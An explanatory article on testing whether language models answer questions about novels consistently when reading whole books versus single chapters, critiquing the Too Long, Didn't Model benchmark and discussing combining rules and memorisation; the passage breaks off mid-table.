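# Measuring whether language models answer consistently across long and short contexts without human labels

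## What the comparison measures and why it is used

Consistency across context lengths is the degree to which a language model gives the same answer about a long text whether it reads the text all at once or in pieces. A tester can measure it without knowing the right answer. The model answers a question about each chapter of a book separately, a fixed rule merges those answers into one, and the tester compares the result with the model's answer when it receives the entire book. *Too Long, Didn't Model* (Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues, 2025) is the main published example and applied the procedure to forty English-language novels. Testers use this method largely to save money, because checking answers about a book normally requires a person who has read it, and hiring such people is expensive.

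### What a context window promises

Language models process text as tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) uses a rate of 1.33 tokens per word to estimate the length of *The Great Gatsby* at about 64,000 tokens, *Great Expectations* at 245,000 and *War and Peace* at 753,000. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once, and it has to fit the instructions, the question and any earlier conversation as well as the text.

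Context windows have grown quickly. The timeline in *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) begins with GPT-3, which had a window of 2,048 tokens in May 2020, or perhaps five pages of a novel. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached one million tokens in February 2024, and Grok 4.20 reached two million in February 2026. Of the eight current models that Belcak and colleagues list, three can fit *War and Peace* in their windows. The other five have windows of 200,000 to 262,000 tokens.

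But a model can accept a million tokens without error and still use them poorly. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) gave this as the reason for building a public ranking of long-context ability. How much a model's performance drops over a long input depends a good deal on the task. Finding a passage is nearly solved in the best models. In March 2026, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) compared three models on a test with eight target passages hidden in a very long text. At or near a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76%, GPT-5.4 36.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 24.5%. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on OpenAI's eight-passage test at 512,000 to a million tokens, according to *GPT‑6 Astra* (Willison, 2026).

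Models still do worse on longer inputs when a task involves more than finding information. On GraphWalks, where the model must follow links through a network described in the input, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, according to Agentpedia's summary of Anthropic's system card. On *CorpusQA* (2026), whose questions require analysis across a whole collection of documents, the older Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 80.19 at 128,000 tokens to 50.73 at a million. The drop can also vary between tasks for the same model. In *LEAPS* (2026), which covered 30 models, the standardised score of Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 2.04 to 0.82 between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens on one group of tasks, but only from 1.00 to 0.91 on another.

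Performance also depends on how hard the task is, not just on input length. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its synthetic inputs at 128,000 tokens and made the tasks harder, and models that had done well on the easy versions did badly. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 fell to near chance on the deepest chains of deduction, although the inputs were well within its advertised context window.

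So nobody can infer from a model's context window size or its retrieval test score how well it will answer a particular kind of question about a particular kind of long text. Somebody has to test the model on such questions and texts, then judge the answers.

### Why answer keys for books are scarce

The usual way to decide is with gold labels, which are answers that people have produced or checked and that the test treats as correct. One easy way to get them is to plant the answer. The tester inserts a sentence into a long document and asks the model for the fact in that sentence, a design called "needle in a haystack". Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024), in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, object that the planted sentence is unrelated to the text around it, which makes it easier to find, and that the test is a poor proxy for real use. To produce or check answers about what happens in a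 book, a person has to have read it.

Three projects show the work that human labels require. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, had readers check individual claims in model-written summaries of novels. Karpinska and colleagues (2024) had readers write pairs of statements about a novel, one true and one false. Wang, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *NovelQA*, had students write questions with answers and supporting evidence.

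| Project | Books | Labelled items | Pay | Total cost | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 26 | 3,158 claims | $200 per book | $5,200 | about $1.65 |
| Karpinska and colleagues | 67 | 1,001 pairs | $3–5 per pair | $3,330 | about $3.33 |
| Wang and colleagues | 89 | 2,305 questions | $1.11–1.39 per question | about $3,500 | about $1.52 |

These sums are small because all three projects relied on annotators who already knew the books, so nobody paid for the reading. Kim and colleagues say that having people read books of this length just to label them is infeasible in both money and time. Their $200 paid for about eleven hours of checking per book by annotators who had already read the books for pleasure.

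A rough calculation gives the size of the hidden bill. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling*, put a novel of 560,000 words at 60 hours of human reading. At that speed the average book in the set that Karpinska and colleagues assembled, at 98,587 words, takes ten and a half hours. Their annotators earned roughly $18 to $30 an hour. Paying for the reading too would have added something like $190 to $320 per book, or $13,000 to $21,000 for all 67, to a project that cost $3,330. Checking the labels takes more readers again: for six of the books the team hired a second person who had read the same novel. (The labels held up well, with agreement on 148 of 152.)

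Relying on people who have already read a book also limits testers to widely read books, which models have seen in training along with reviews, study guides and plot summaries. A model that learned the ending of *Great Expectations* in training can answer questions about it without using any of the 245,000 tokens in its context window. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, found that some commercial models can reproduce large parts of certain famous books almost word for word, though the share was small for most of the books tested.

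Using recent books avoids the problem for a while. Karpinska and colleagues chose novels from 2023 and 2024, apart from four classics, so that models could not rely on what they had learned in training. But Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026, has training data up to January 2026, according to Anthropic's specification page, *Claude Fable 5*, so a tester can no longer assume that those novels are new to the model. The labels are no less correct, but a right answer is now weaker evidence that the model used the text. Karpinska and colleagues foresaw this and promised to add new books, which requires paying new readers each time.

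Hamilton and colleagues say they compare each model only with itself, without labels, because labelling whole novels is expensive and slow. Their study of seven models cost $600 in computing. Working without labels doesn't stop memorisation from affecting the answers, since a model can draw on a memorised plot as easily for an answer about a chapter as for one about the whole book.

### A six-chapter example

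For example, a test might use an invented story with six chapters and three characters, Ruth, Victor and Agnes. The question is where each character ends up. The tester first cuts the story into chunks, pieces short enough for the model to handle well, which in this case are the chapters. The model receives one chapter at a time and outputs the last known location of each character who appears in it. These six outputs are the short-context answers.

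| Chapter | Short-context answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ruth: the farm. Victor: the farm. |
| 2 | Victor: the harbour. |
| 3 | Agnes: the inn. |
| 4 | Ruth: the harbour. |
| 5 | Victor: aboard a ship. |
| 6 | Agnes: the farm. |

A combining rule then turns the six answers into one. For this question, the rule is to keep the latest place for each character. Chapter 4 overrides chapter 1 for Ruth, chapter 5 overrides chapters 1 and 2 for Victor, and chapter 6 overrides chapter 3 for Agnes. That leaves Ruth at the harbour, Victor aboard a ship and Agnes at the farm. This combined answer is called the chunk-based reference, and it replaces the gold label used in an ordinary test. Other questions need other rules. For a summary, a tester would join the chapter summaries end to end, and for the total number of days that pass, the tester would add up the days in each chapter.

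Then the model receives all six chapters together and answers the same question once. Suppose this long-context answer puts Ruth and Victor at the harbour and Agnes at the farm. It matches the reference for two of the three characters. The simplest agreement score, which measures how closely the two answers match, is therefore 2/3, or about 0.67.

Given only chapter 5, the model placed Victor on the ship, but when five other chapters were included, it placed him where he had been in chapter 2. A person can notice this mismatch without reading the story, and the same procedure works unchanged on a 300,000-word novel.

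### Accuracy, repeatability and consistency

It is easy to slide from "the model gave the same answer" to "the model was right", so three properties need separate names.

An answer is accurate if it is correct. For example, the answer that Victor is aboard a ship when the story ends is accurate if he really is. Checking this requires the text and someone who has read it.

Repeatability means that the same input gives the same answer, which is not guaranteed with language models. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) lists non-determinism, the tendency to produce different outputs from identical inputs, among the properties that make these systems hard to test. A tester measures repeatability by submitting the whole story twice and comparing the two results.

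Consistency across lengths means that the whole and the parts give the same answer, and it is what the six-chapter comparison measures.

A model can have one of these properties without the others. A model that puts Victor at the harbour every time it receives the full story is repeatable but wrong. Or suppose that in chapter 5 Victor boards the ship but slips back ashore before it sails, and the model misses his return both when it reads the chapter alone and when it reads the whole story. Its two answers match, so it is consistent, but both are wrong.

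A consistency score means little until the tester knows the repeat ceiling, which is the agreement score between two runs of the same model on the same input. If two runs on the same full story agree only 90% of the time, some of the disagreement between the whole and the parts is ordinary run-to-run variation and has nothing to do with length.

### Testing a relation when the answer is unknown

Software engineers had a version of this problem long before language models. In metamorphic testing, which T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed in 1998, the tester runs a program on several related inputs and checks a relation that should hold between the outputs. If the relation fails, something is wrong. The tester can detect this without knowing the right output for any single input. Terragni's example is squaring, where a number and its negative must give the same result.

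This comparison is meant for the oracle problem, a term the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) applies to cases where the expected output is unknown, ambiguous or prohibitively expensive to obtain. Questions about novels mostly fall into the last category, since the answer exists but finding it takes a patient reader.

For the six-chapter story the relation can be written in one line. Let c₁ to c₆ be the chapters, f the model's answer to the question, and g the combining rule. Then the test checks whether

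g(f(c₁), f(c₂), …, f(c₆)) = f(c₁c₂…c₆)

where the right-hand side is the answer to all six chapters together. Strict equality is too much to demand of answers in ordinary prose, which is why testers use an agreement score. The economy of the approach lies in reuse. Once a tester has settled on g, the same line applies to any number of books, with no new labels for any of them.

A failed relation can be a false alarm. Terragni reports that his group ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models and examined 937 of the reported failures by hand. About 62% were real faults. Causes of false alarms include input changes that accidentally altered the meaning and pairs of outputs that differed but were both acceptable. The second kind would occur in the story if one answer placed Ruth at "the harbour" and the other placed her at "the docks".

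Even a genuine failure shows only that at least one of the two answers is wrong, not which one. To treat the disagreement over Victor as an error in the long-context answer, a tester has to make two assumptions.

One condition is that the task is decomposable, meaning that correct answers for the chunks are enough to compute the correct answer for the whole text. For example, finding a final location is decomposable if each move takes place entirely within a chapter and the latest move determines the answer.

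The comparison also assumes that the short-context answers are better. Hamilton and colleagues give as their reason that developers often train models first on stretches of about 4,096 tokens and only later on longer ones. The average chapter in the forty novels they use has 2,845 words, or 3,696 tokens, so it fits within that initial training length. A whole novel can be dozens of times longer.

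## A benchmark of forty novels, and what it found

Hamilton and colleagues released the Too Long, Didn't Model benchmark in May 2025. A revised version came out in March 2026 in the proceedings of the *10th Joint SIGHUM Workshop on Computational Linguistics*. The revision adds an author, Mia Ferrante, and a fuller account of how the team chose its books, but it prints the same table of scores for the same seven models and forty texts. All the published scores therefore come from models released in late 2024 and early 2025.

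### Forty texts in four length groups

To find books, the team matched the catalogue of Project Gutenberg, a free online library of out-of-copyright works, with MultiHATHI, a collection of fiction from the HathiTrust digital library. This produced 6,219 English works of fiction averaging 241 pages. The team then sampled from these at random and kept the first ten suitable texts in each of four length groups: under 32,000 tokens, 32,000 to 64,000, 64,000 to 128,000, and over 128,000. The texts have 27 chapters on average.

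Few of the novels are famous. The list includes *Frank Reade, Jr., Fighting the Terror of the Coast* and *Dorothy Dainty's Gay Times*. The best-known titles are probably *Esther Waters* and *Under Two Flags*. Obscurity is useful because a model is less likely to know the plot already.

In the 2026 version, Hamilton and colleagues say they excluded anthologies and short story collections and kept books that appear to tell a single story in chronological order. The published list doesn't quite fit that description. Five of the forty entries are parts of longer novels: volume 2 of *The Battle of the Strong*, part 12 of *The Caxtons*, volume 5 of *Godolphin*, book 10 of *What Will He Do With It?* and volume 2 of *The Earl's Promise*. Another combines Willa Cather's *Alexander's Bridge* with *The Barrel Organ*, a separate work by Alfred Noyes. Two more, *The Backwoodsmen* and *Discourses of Keidansky*,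 may be collections of stories or sketches and are worth checking before the list is reused.

The model receives the same pages whether it reads them together or chapter by chapter, so the basic comparison is still valid for a fragment of a novel. But three of the five fragments are in the shortest length group, along with children's books such as *The Story of a China Cat* and *Our Little Hawaiian Cousin*, and none are in the longest. A drop in score from one length group to the next may therefore reflect the kind of book as well as its length.

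### Three questions about each book

The benchmark has three tasks. The table shows the combining rule for each and how the team compares the resulting reference with the long-context answer.

| Task | Answer for one chapter | Combining rule | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | One sentence on what happens | Join the sentences in order | Similarity of meaning |
| Locations | Where each character was last | Keep the latest place for each character | Overlap of the two lists, plus similarity of meaning |
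| Time | How much story time passes | Add up the chapters, in seconds | Relative error |

All three agreement scores run from 0 to 1. (Whether the rules are valid is a separate question. Adding up chapters, for example, counts the same week twice if two chapters cover it.)

The wording of the time task is also flawed. The paper describes the task as an estimate in hours, days, months or years, but the prompt in the appendix allows only minutes, hours or days, and gives 30 minutes, 6 hours and 1 day as examples. For a family saga, a model has to convert decades into days, and the examples may lower its estimate.

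Each question also comes in four versions, which cover the first 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the chapters. Hamilton and colleagues call these portions windows of interest. With a 25% window on a forty-chapter novel, the model receives all forty chapters but has to answer as if the story stopped after chapter 10, and the tester builds the reference from those ten chapters only. This tests whether the model can ignore what it has read as well as use it.

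To estimate what unrelated answers would score, the team compared 1,440 random pairs for each model. These chance baselines differ a lot between tasks. Two unrelated summaries score about 0.26, since most novels involve people, houses and journeys, while two unrelated lists of locations score essentially zero, because different books mention different places.

### Does consistency break down beyond 64,000 tokens?

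The paper's main claim is that none of the seven models keeps a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens. Readers can check this claim for each task in the main table, where every score is an average over ten novels, with the whole text as input and a question about all the chapters. Gemma 3 27b, Qwen 3 32b and Mistral Small 3.1 have context windows of 128,000 tokens, so they have no scores for the longest group of novels. The team also turned off Qwen's step-by-step reasoning to make it comparable to the other models.

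Agreement scores for summaries:

| Model | Under 32k | 32–64k | 64–128k | Over 128k | Chance baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.62 | – | 0.24 |
| Gemma 3 27b | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.16 | – | 0.25 |
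| Qwen 3 32b | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.62 | – | 0.26 |

On summaries, the headline finding does not hold for three of the seven models. GPT-4.1's score is flat from the shortest novels to the longest, Llama 4 Scout's is nearly flat, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's ends within 0.03 of its best. The other four models' scores fall, though two of those declines need a closer look.

DeepSeek V3 drops to 0.30 on the longest novels, just above chance. Hamilton and colleagues list it with a context window of one million tokens and a release date of February 2025. But DeepSeek (2024), the company that built the model, describes extending its context to 32,000 tokens and then to 128,000. The date is also wrong, since *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models in academic research, puts the release in December 2024. Hamilton and colleagues may have used the March 2025 update, but *Challenges and Applications of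 Large Language Models* (2025) gives that version a 128,000-token window as well.

So the longest novels did not fit, except perhaps one or two near the boundary. The paper does not explain what happened to the excess text. The service that ran the model may have cut it off or rejected the request. Either way, DeepSeek's scores in that column are not evidence of poor reading, and they should probably be replaced with dashes, like those of the three smaller models. Only three models had a fair test above 128,000 tokens, and all three maintained their summary scores.

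Gemma 3 27b's score of 0.16 is also odd, because it is below the model's chance baseline. A summary of some other novel would have matched the reference better. A model that had muddled the plot would still have written about the right sort of people and events, and should have scored above 0.25. A score this low suggests that many of the answers were blank, cut short or garbled. If failed answers scored zero and the rest scored 0.66, as in the next shorter group, then the model failed on seven or eight of the ten novels. Readers can't check this, because the paper prints sample answers only from GPT-4.1, for one short book.

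Agreement scores for locations:

| Model | Under 32k | 32–64k | 64–128k | Over 128k | Chance baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.11 | – | 0.01 |
| Gemma 3 27b | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.01 | – | 0.00 |
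| Qwen 3 32b | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.04 | – | 0.00 |

The results for locations best support the headline finding. All seven models score lower between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens than in the next shorter group, and their average halves from 0.16 to 0.08. But stability was already low at shorter lengths. The highest score in the table is 0.27, and Qwen had dropped from 0.25 to 0.06 before reaching 64,000 tokens.

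Some of the variation in scores is also noise. GPT-4.1 rises from 0.17 to 0.27 as the novels get longer, then falls to 0.16. Greater length is unlikely to have helped it, so the rise probably comes from which ten books were in each group. If the choice of books can move a score by 0.1, Llama 4 Scout's fall from 0.10 to 0.07 is very weak evidence of a real decline. The table has no error margins to show whether these changes are larger than the noise.

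Agreement scores for time, with the highest scores on the longest novels first:

| Model | Under 32k | 32–64k | 64–128k | Over 128k | Chance baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.59 | – | 0.26 |
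| Qwen 3 32b | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.56 | – | 0.32 |
| Gemma 3 27b | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.50 | – | 0.22 |

The consistency of time estimates barely changes at 64,000 tokens. The average across the seven models is 0.58 just below that length and 0.56 just above it. GPT-4.1 falls to 0.38 on the longest novels, against a baseline of 0.35, so its answers there are hardly more consistent than unrelated ones. Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.0 Flash score 0.58 and 0.63 on the same books. The paper calls GPT-4.1 the most consistent model across all lengths, which is true of its summaries but not of its time estimates.

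The headline claim holds if a "stable" model must be stable on all three tasks, but it then depends almost entirely on the location results. The paper's discussion is more qualified than its abstract, describing Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.0 Flash as reliable on summaries and time at every length. The paper is also inconsistent about which tasks decline most. In the results, summaries and locations fall faster than time, but in the conclusion the decline is greatest "especially for non-summary tasks", which would include time.

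The paper has even less evidence for its conclusion that long-context ability improves linearly with model size. DeepSeek V3 is the largest of the seven models whose size is public, with 671 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), of which it uses 37 billion for each token. It still scores below the smaller Llama 4 Scout on summaries of novels between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens long, which do fit in DeepSeek V3's window. OpenAI and Google have not published the sizes of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so nobody outside those companies can plot the linear relationship that the paper describes.

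### Five ways to present a novel

A low score on a long novel could have several causes. For example, the model might fail to track where chapters begin, or material the question doesn't cover might interfere with its answer. To separate these causes, the team changed the input in controlled ways, which they call treatments.

| Treatment | What the model receives | What it isolates | Reported effect |
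|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | The title and author, with no text | Agreement that needs no reading | Summaries lose about a third, locations fall to near zero, time is unchanged |
| Whole text | The novel, unaltered | The ordinary long-context answer | Scores fall as novels get longer |
| One chapter per message | The whole novel, with each chapter in its own user message | Whether clearer chapter breaks help | Little consistent change |
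| Cut to the window | Only the chapters that the question covers | Whether surplus text does harm | Higher scores for partial windows |
| Shuffled chapters | All the chapters in random order | Whether the model depends on order | Lower summary and location scores for short windows, no consistent change for time |

The team also combined the separate messages, the cutting and the shuffling in every possible way, giving nine treatments in all. With forty texts and four windows, each model produced 1,440 long-context answers per task.

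Cutting the text gives the study's cleanest evidence about length, because the book, the question and the reference stay the same and only the amount of surplus text changes. The comparison between length groups, by contrast, compares ten books with ten different ones. Removing the surplus raised scores, most of all for short windows and long novels, as one would expect if extra text hurts performance.

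The later chapters could hurt the model's answers in two ways. The model may read the early chapters less well when thirty more follow them. Or it may read them well but fail to stop at chapter 10, and report where a character is at the end of the book. Cutting the text removes both problems, so it doesn't show which one occurred. A tester could tell them apart by replacing the later chapters with chapters from an unrelated novel, which would keep the input long but contain no later locations for the same characters.

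When the window is 100% of the chapters, the cut text and the whole text are identical inputs. If Hamilton and colleagues ran both, the study already contains repeated runs of the same model on the same novel, and comparing them would give the repeat ceiling. They do not report that comparison, so readers can't tell how much of the gap between GPT-4.1's 0.82 and a perfect 1 is ordinary variation between runs.

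The shuffling experiment is harder to interpret. The paper concludes that models benefit from text in its original order, and suggests that some track a story inflexibly. But in the one shuffled answer it prints, GPT-4.1 lists chapters I to V in the right order, so the chapter headings probably stayed in the text, which would let the model sort the chapters by number. Shuffling still changes where the relevant chapters are. For a 25% window, the model could previously read the start of the input and ignore the rest, but after the shuffle it has to pick out ten chapters scattered among forty.

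This would explain why shuffling hurt mainly when the window was short. It also fits the finding that every combination that included cutting raised scores for partial windows, even when the chapters were shuffled. If disorder itself were the main problem, shuffling should still have lowered scores after the irrelevant chapters were cut.

These effects all come from an appendix figure that averages over the seven models, and its time scores don't match the main table. No time score in the table is higher than 0.67, but the figure's axis for the same condition starts at 0.775. An average can't be higher than every number that went into it, so the team must have calculated the two sets of scores differently, and neither version of the paper explains how. The table's chance baselines for time therefore can't be applied to the figure, and readers can't tell whether 0.85 is a good score there.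 The summary and location scores don't have this mismatch. The figure also labels its vertical axis "Accuracy", although the study has no correct answers to measure accuracy against.

### How much can a model answer from the title?

The title-only treatment matters most for interpreting the benchmark, because it measures how well a model can do without reading the novel. When estimating how much time passes in the story, a model given only the title and author comes as close to the sum of the chapter estimates as a model given the whole novel. It can presumably guess that a Christmas story lasts a few days and a Victorian family novel lasts years. The time scores are therefore weak evidence about reading, regardless of how they change as the novels get longer.

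Without the book's text, summaries lose about a third of their score, which the paper presents as "limited evidence of memorization". But the average summary score in the main table is about 0.70, so losing a third leaves roughly 0.47. Unrelated summaries score about 0.26, so nearly half of the agreement above that baseline remains.

This doesn't prove that the models remember the books, because titles can reveal a lot about the plot. The subtitle of *Tom Swift and His Undersea Search*, for example, mentions treasure at the bottom of the Atlantic. A model that had never seen the book could still write a dozen sentences about a young inventor, a submarine and sunken treasure, and these would earn credit under a measure based on similarity of meaning. The title-only score therefore mixes guesswork with memory.

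The location results are better evidence for the paper's claim. A model can't guess the names of minor characters from a title, and the location scores fell to near zero when the models had only the title. This suggests the models remembered little about who is in these mostly obscure books. But the scores with the full text were only 0.10 to 0.25 on the shortest novels, so the drop was small.

Two features of the prompts may also make the scores understate what models remember. The title-only prompt begins by falsely telling the model that it was given a narrative, and a model that objects instead of answering will score badly even if it remembers the book perfectly. The sample prompt for *The Battle of the Strong* gives the title of the full novel and covers chapters 1 to 12, without mentioning that the text in the benchmark is volume 2. A model that remembered the whole novel perfectly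 would probably summarise its opening chapters, which would count as a failure. The other four fragments may have the same problem.

Models can clearly summarise well-known books in detail from memory. In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) had nine models summarise 150 public-domain novels, both with the full text and with only the title and author. Another model then matched each summary sentence to the chapters it described. About 5% of sentences matched no chapter when the models had the full text, compared with 23% when they had only the title and author, so roughly three quarters of the sentences written from memory or guesswork matched something in the book.

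One of these title-only summaries, of the vampire story *Carmilla*, includes details that nobody could guess from the title: General Spielsdorf's attack with an axe, the anagrams that link the vampire's various names, and the blood in her coffin. The title-only answers share little wording with Wikipedia's summaries. On a scale of 0 to 100 for word-for-word overlap, they averaged 3.6, against 1.2 for Wikipedia summaries of different books, so the models seem to retain the plot rather than the wording.

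The two studies are compatible, since they used very different books. Hicke and colleagues needed novels with a plot summary on Wikipedia, which favours famous books, while the benchmark's forty texts were randomly sampled. The matching of sentences to chapters was also imperfect. The model that did it scored 80 out of 100 against human judgements in a test on four novels, and a vague sentence can easily match some chapter.

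Remembering a novel can hide the effect of length on a model's score. All the long-context prompts in the benchmark include the title and author, even when the full text follows. A model that loses track of a 150,000-token novel can therefore answer from memory and keep its score steady. Models have more opportunity to do this in the longest group, which includes *Esther Waters* and *Under Two Flags*, than in a group with *Our Little Hawaiian Cousin*. GPT-4.1's steady scores, from 0.80 to 0.82, could therefore reflect good reading, good memory or some of each. Its own title-only scores would help to decide, but the paper reports only the average for all seven models.

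To avoid this, a tester can publish title-only scores for each model and length group, and count how many characters the model names correctly that the title doesn't mention. A more ambitious remedy is to add text that no model can have seen. A poster at the HKADH conference described a benchmark in which the model receives a novel and a newly written prequel about one of its characters, and has to decide whether the two contradict each other. Because the prequel is new, the model can't have memorised the answer. But it could still compare the prequel with a remembered plot instead of the supplied text, and people would have to label which prequels contradict their novels.

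### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the benchmark on later models. The closest thing is the study by Hicke and colleagues, which shares three authors with the benchmark and includes GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its novels average 147,173 tokens, longer than most of the forty texts, and the longest has 488,101. The study compares the models with human readers based on which chapters their summaries mention. It doesn't compare long-context answers with answers for single chapters, so it has no agreement scores.

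By that measure, the best models cover long novels about as fully as people do. Wikipedia's summaries left out 22% of the chapters. GPT 5.4 left out 17% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24%, and those averages include summaries written from the title alone. Llama 4 Scout, the only model that wrote summaries in both studies, left out 35%.

Human summaries covered the whole book fairly evenly, while most models' summaries concentrated on the ending. This tendency was stronger when the models had the full text than when they had only the title, and it increased with model size. The forty-novel benchmark could easily miss it, because the summary prompt requires one sentence per chapter, which forces the model to cover the book evenly. A model could score 0.80 on that task and still write an uneven summary without that requirement.

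Hicke and colleagues also looked for a cause inside one small model, Qwen 3.5 9b. A model gives different weights to different parts of its input as it writes, and the researchers checked whether the chapter with the most weight was one that the sentence described. For *Carmilla*, which has 17 chapters, the two matched in 86% to 95% of cases, depending on the prompt. For *Rookwood*, which has 51, they matched in only 25% to 33%. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the range for *Kim* was 41% to 70% even though it has just 15 chapters. Four novels are too few to say what else was involved.

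## Choosing tasks whose answers can be assembled from parts

If the rule for combining chunk answers is wrong for the task, even a model that reads perfectly will give a full-text answer that differs from its chunk-based reference, and the tester will wrongly attribute the difference to the text's length. Plausible rules are easy to invent but sometimes wrong, so the tester has to check the rule before running any model.

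### What makes a task decomposable

Let T be the correct answer to the question about the whole text, and t the correct answer to the question about one chunk. A task is decomposable if some combining rule g gives

T(c₁c₂…cₙ) = g(t(c₁), t(c₂), …, t(cₙ))

for every text in the test. The equation for the six-chapter story looked much the same, but it compared the model's answers, which may be wrong. This one is only about correct answers, so a tester can check it with a pencil and a short invented story.

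The definition needs two limits, or every task would qualify. If a chunk answer could be any length, the model could copy out each chunk in full, and the rule could be "join the copies and answer the question". So the chunk answers have to be much shorter than the chunks, and a few lines of code should be able to apply the rule without reading any prose. In *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) build in the first limit by fixing the format of the chunk outputs in advance, and they ask how much of the right answer the outputs preserve.

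### Five rules and their lookalikes

| Rule | A task that fits | A task that only seems to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | Quote the first sentence of each chapter | Summarise each chapter as a reader of the whole book would |
| Adding | How often does the word "harbour" occur? | How many characters are there? |
| Set union | Which years does the text mention? | Who appears, if some characters have two names? |
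| Latest value | Where is each character at the end of a chronological story? | The same question, if the last chapter is a flashback |
| Maximum | What is the largest sum of money mentioned? | Which character does the text mention most often? |

Adding up the number of characters in each chapter can give the wrong total for a story, because it counts a character again in every chapter where they appear. In the six-chapter story, two characters appear in chapter 1 and one in each later chapter, so adding gives seven, although the story has only Ruth, Victor and Agnes. The tester can fix this with a small change, asking for names instead of a number, then taking the union of the chapter lists to remove duplicates and counting the names left.

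But a union works only if every chapter uses the same name for the same person. In Anthony Trollope's *Christmas at Thompson Hall*, one of the texts in the novel benchmark, Mrs. Brown puts a mustard plaster on the throat of a sleeping stranger in the wrong hotel room. He turns out to be Mr. Jones, her sister's fiancé, so a union of the chapter lists could include both "the stranger" and "Mr. Jones". Hamilton and colleagues give the model the names from earlier chapters along with each new chapter. This helps keep names consistent, but it can't supply a name that is revealed only in a later chapter.

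Joining has the same weakness. GPT-4.1 wrote about "a sleeping stranger" when it summarised Trollope's second chapter alone, but "a stranger, Mr. Jones" when it had the whole text. The long-context answer is better informed, which probably lowers agreement slightly.

The latest-value rule assumes that chapters follow the order of events. If chapter 6 of the invented story ended with Ruth remembering her schooldays, the rule might give her location as a classroom instead of the harbour. *Go Back in Time* (2022), a paper on generating flashbacks, cites a finding that neighbouring events in human-written texts appear in time order 60–70% of the time. The rest won't all be flashbacks, since two events can also happen at once or have no clear order.

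Taking the maximum of each chunk fails when the overall winner doesn't win any single chunk. Suppose one chapter mentions Ruth ten times and Agnes nine times, and the next mentions Victor ten times and Agnes nine times. Ruth and Victor win the chapters, but Agnes leads the book with eighteen mentions. The tester can avoid this error by asking for every character's count in each chapter and adding up each character's counts before taking the maximum.

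### Asking a different question about each chunk

The fix for Agnes works because the question about a chunk can differ from the question about the whole text. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the task is to find the second-smallest number in a long list.

Suppose one chunk contains 3, 9, 12 and 30, and another contains 4, 7, 18 and 25. The second-smallest number overall is 4. If the model returns the second-smallest number in each chunk, the tester gets 9 and 7, and no rule can recover 4 from those. If it returns the two smallest numbers in each chunk, the tester gets 3, 9, 4 and 7, and the second-smallest of these is 4. This always works because only one number in the whole list is smaller than the second-smallest, so the second-smallest must be among the two smallest in its own chunk.

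Finding the Kth smallest number requires the K smallest from each chunk, which is a problem when K is large. To find the median of 10,000 numbers in chunks of 100, the model would simply have to copy out every number in every chunk.

Xu and colleagues use a language model, called a planner, to rewrite the question for the chunks. It correctly changed "the 2nd smallest number" to "the two smallest numbers". It did worse on a multiple-choice question about how people plan to dress for a graduation. Its instructions for each chunk covered only details relevant to one of the four options, so evidence for the other three could be lost before the combining step. A planner can suggest chunk questions, but a person should still check them.

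### Why chapter durations don't add up to story time

Elapsed time seems like a natural quantity to add up across the parts of a text. One test is to give the six-chapter story a calendar in which chapter 2 starts a month after chapter 1 ends.

| Chapter | Days of the story it covers | Correct duration in days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | 2 |
| 2 | 33–35 | 3 |
| 3 | 33–35, at the inn | 3 |
| 4 | 36 | 1 |
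| 5 | 37–41 | 5 |
| 6 | 42, with a flashback to days 1–2 | 3 |

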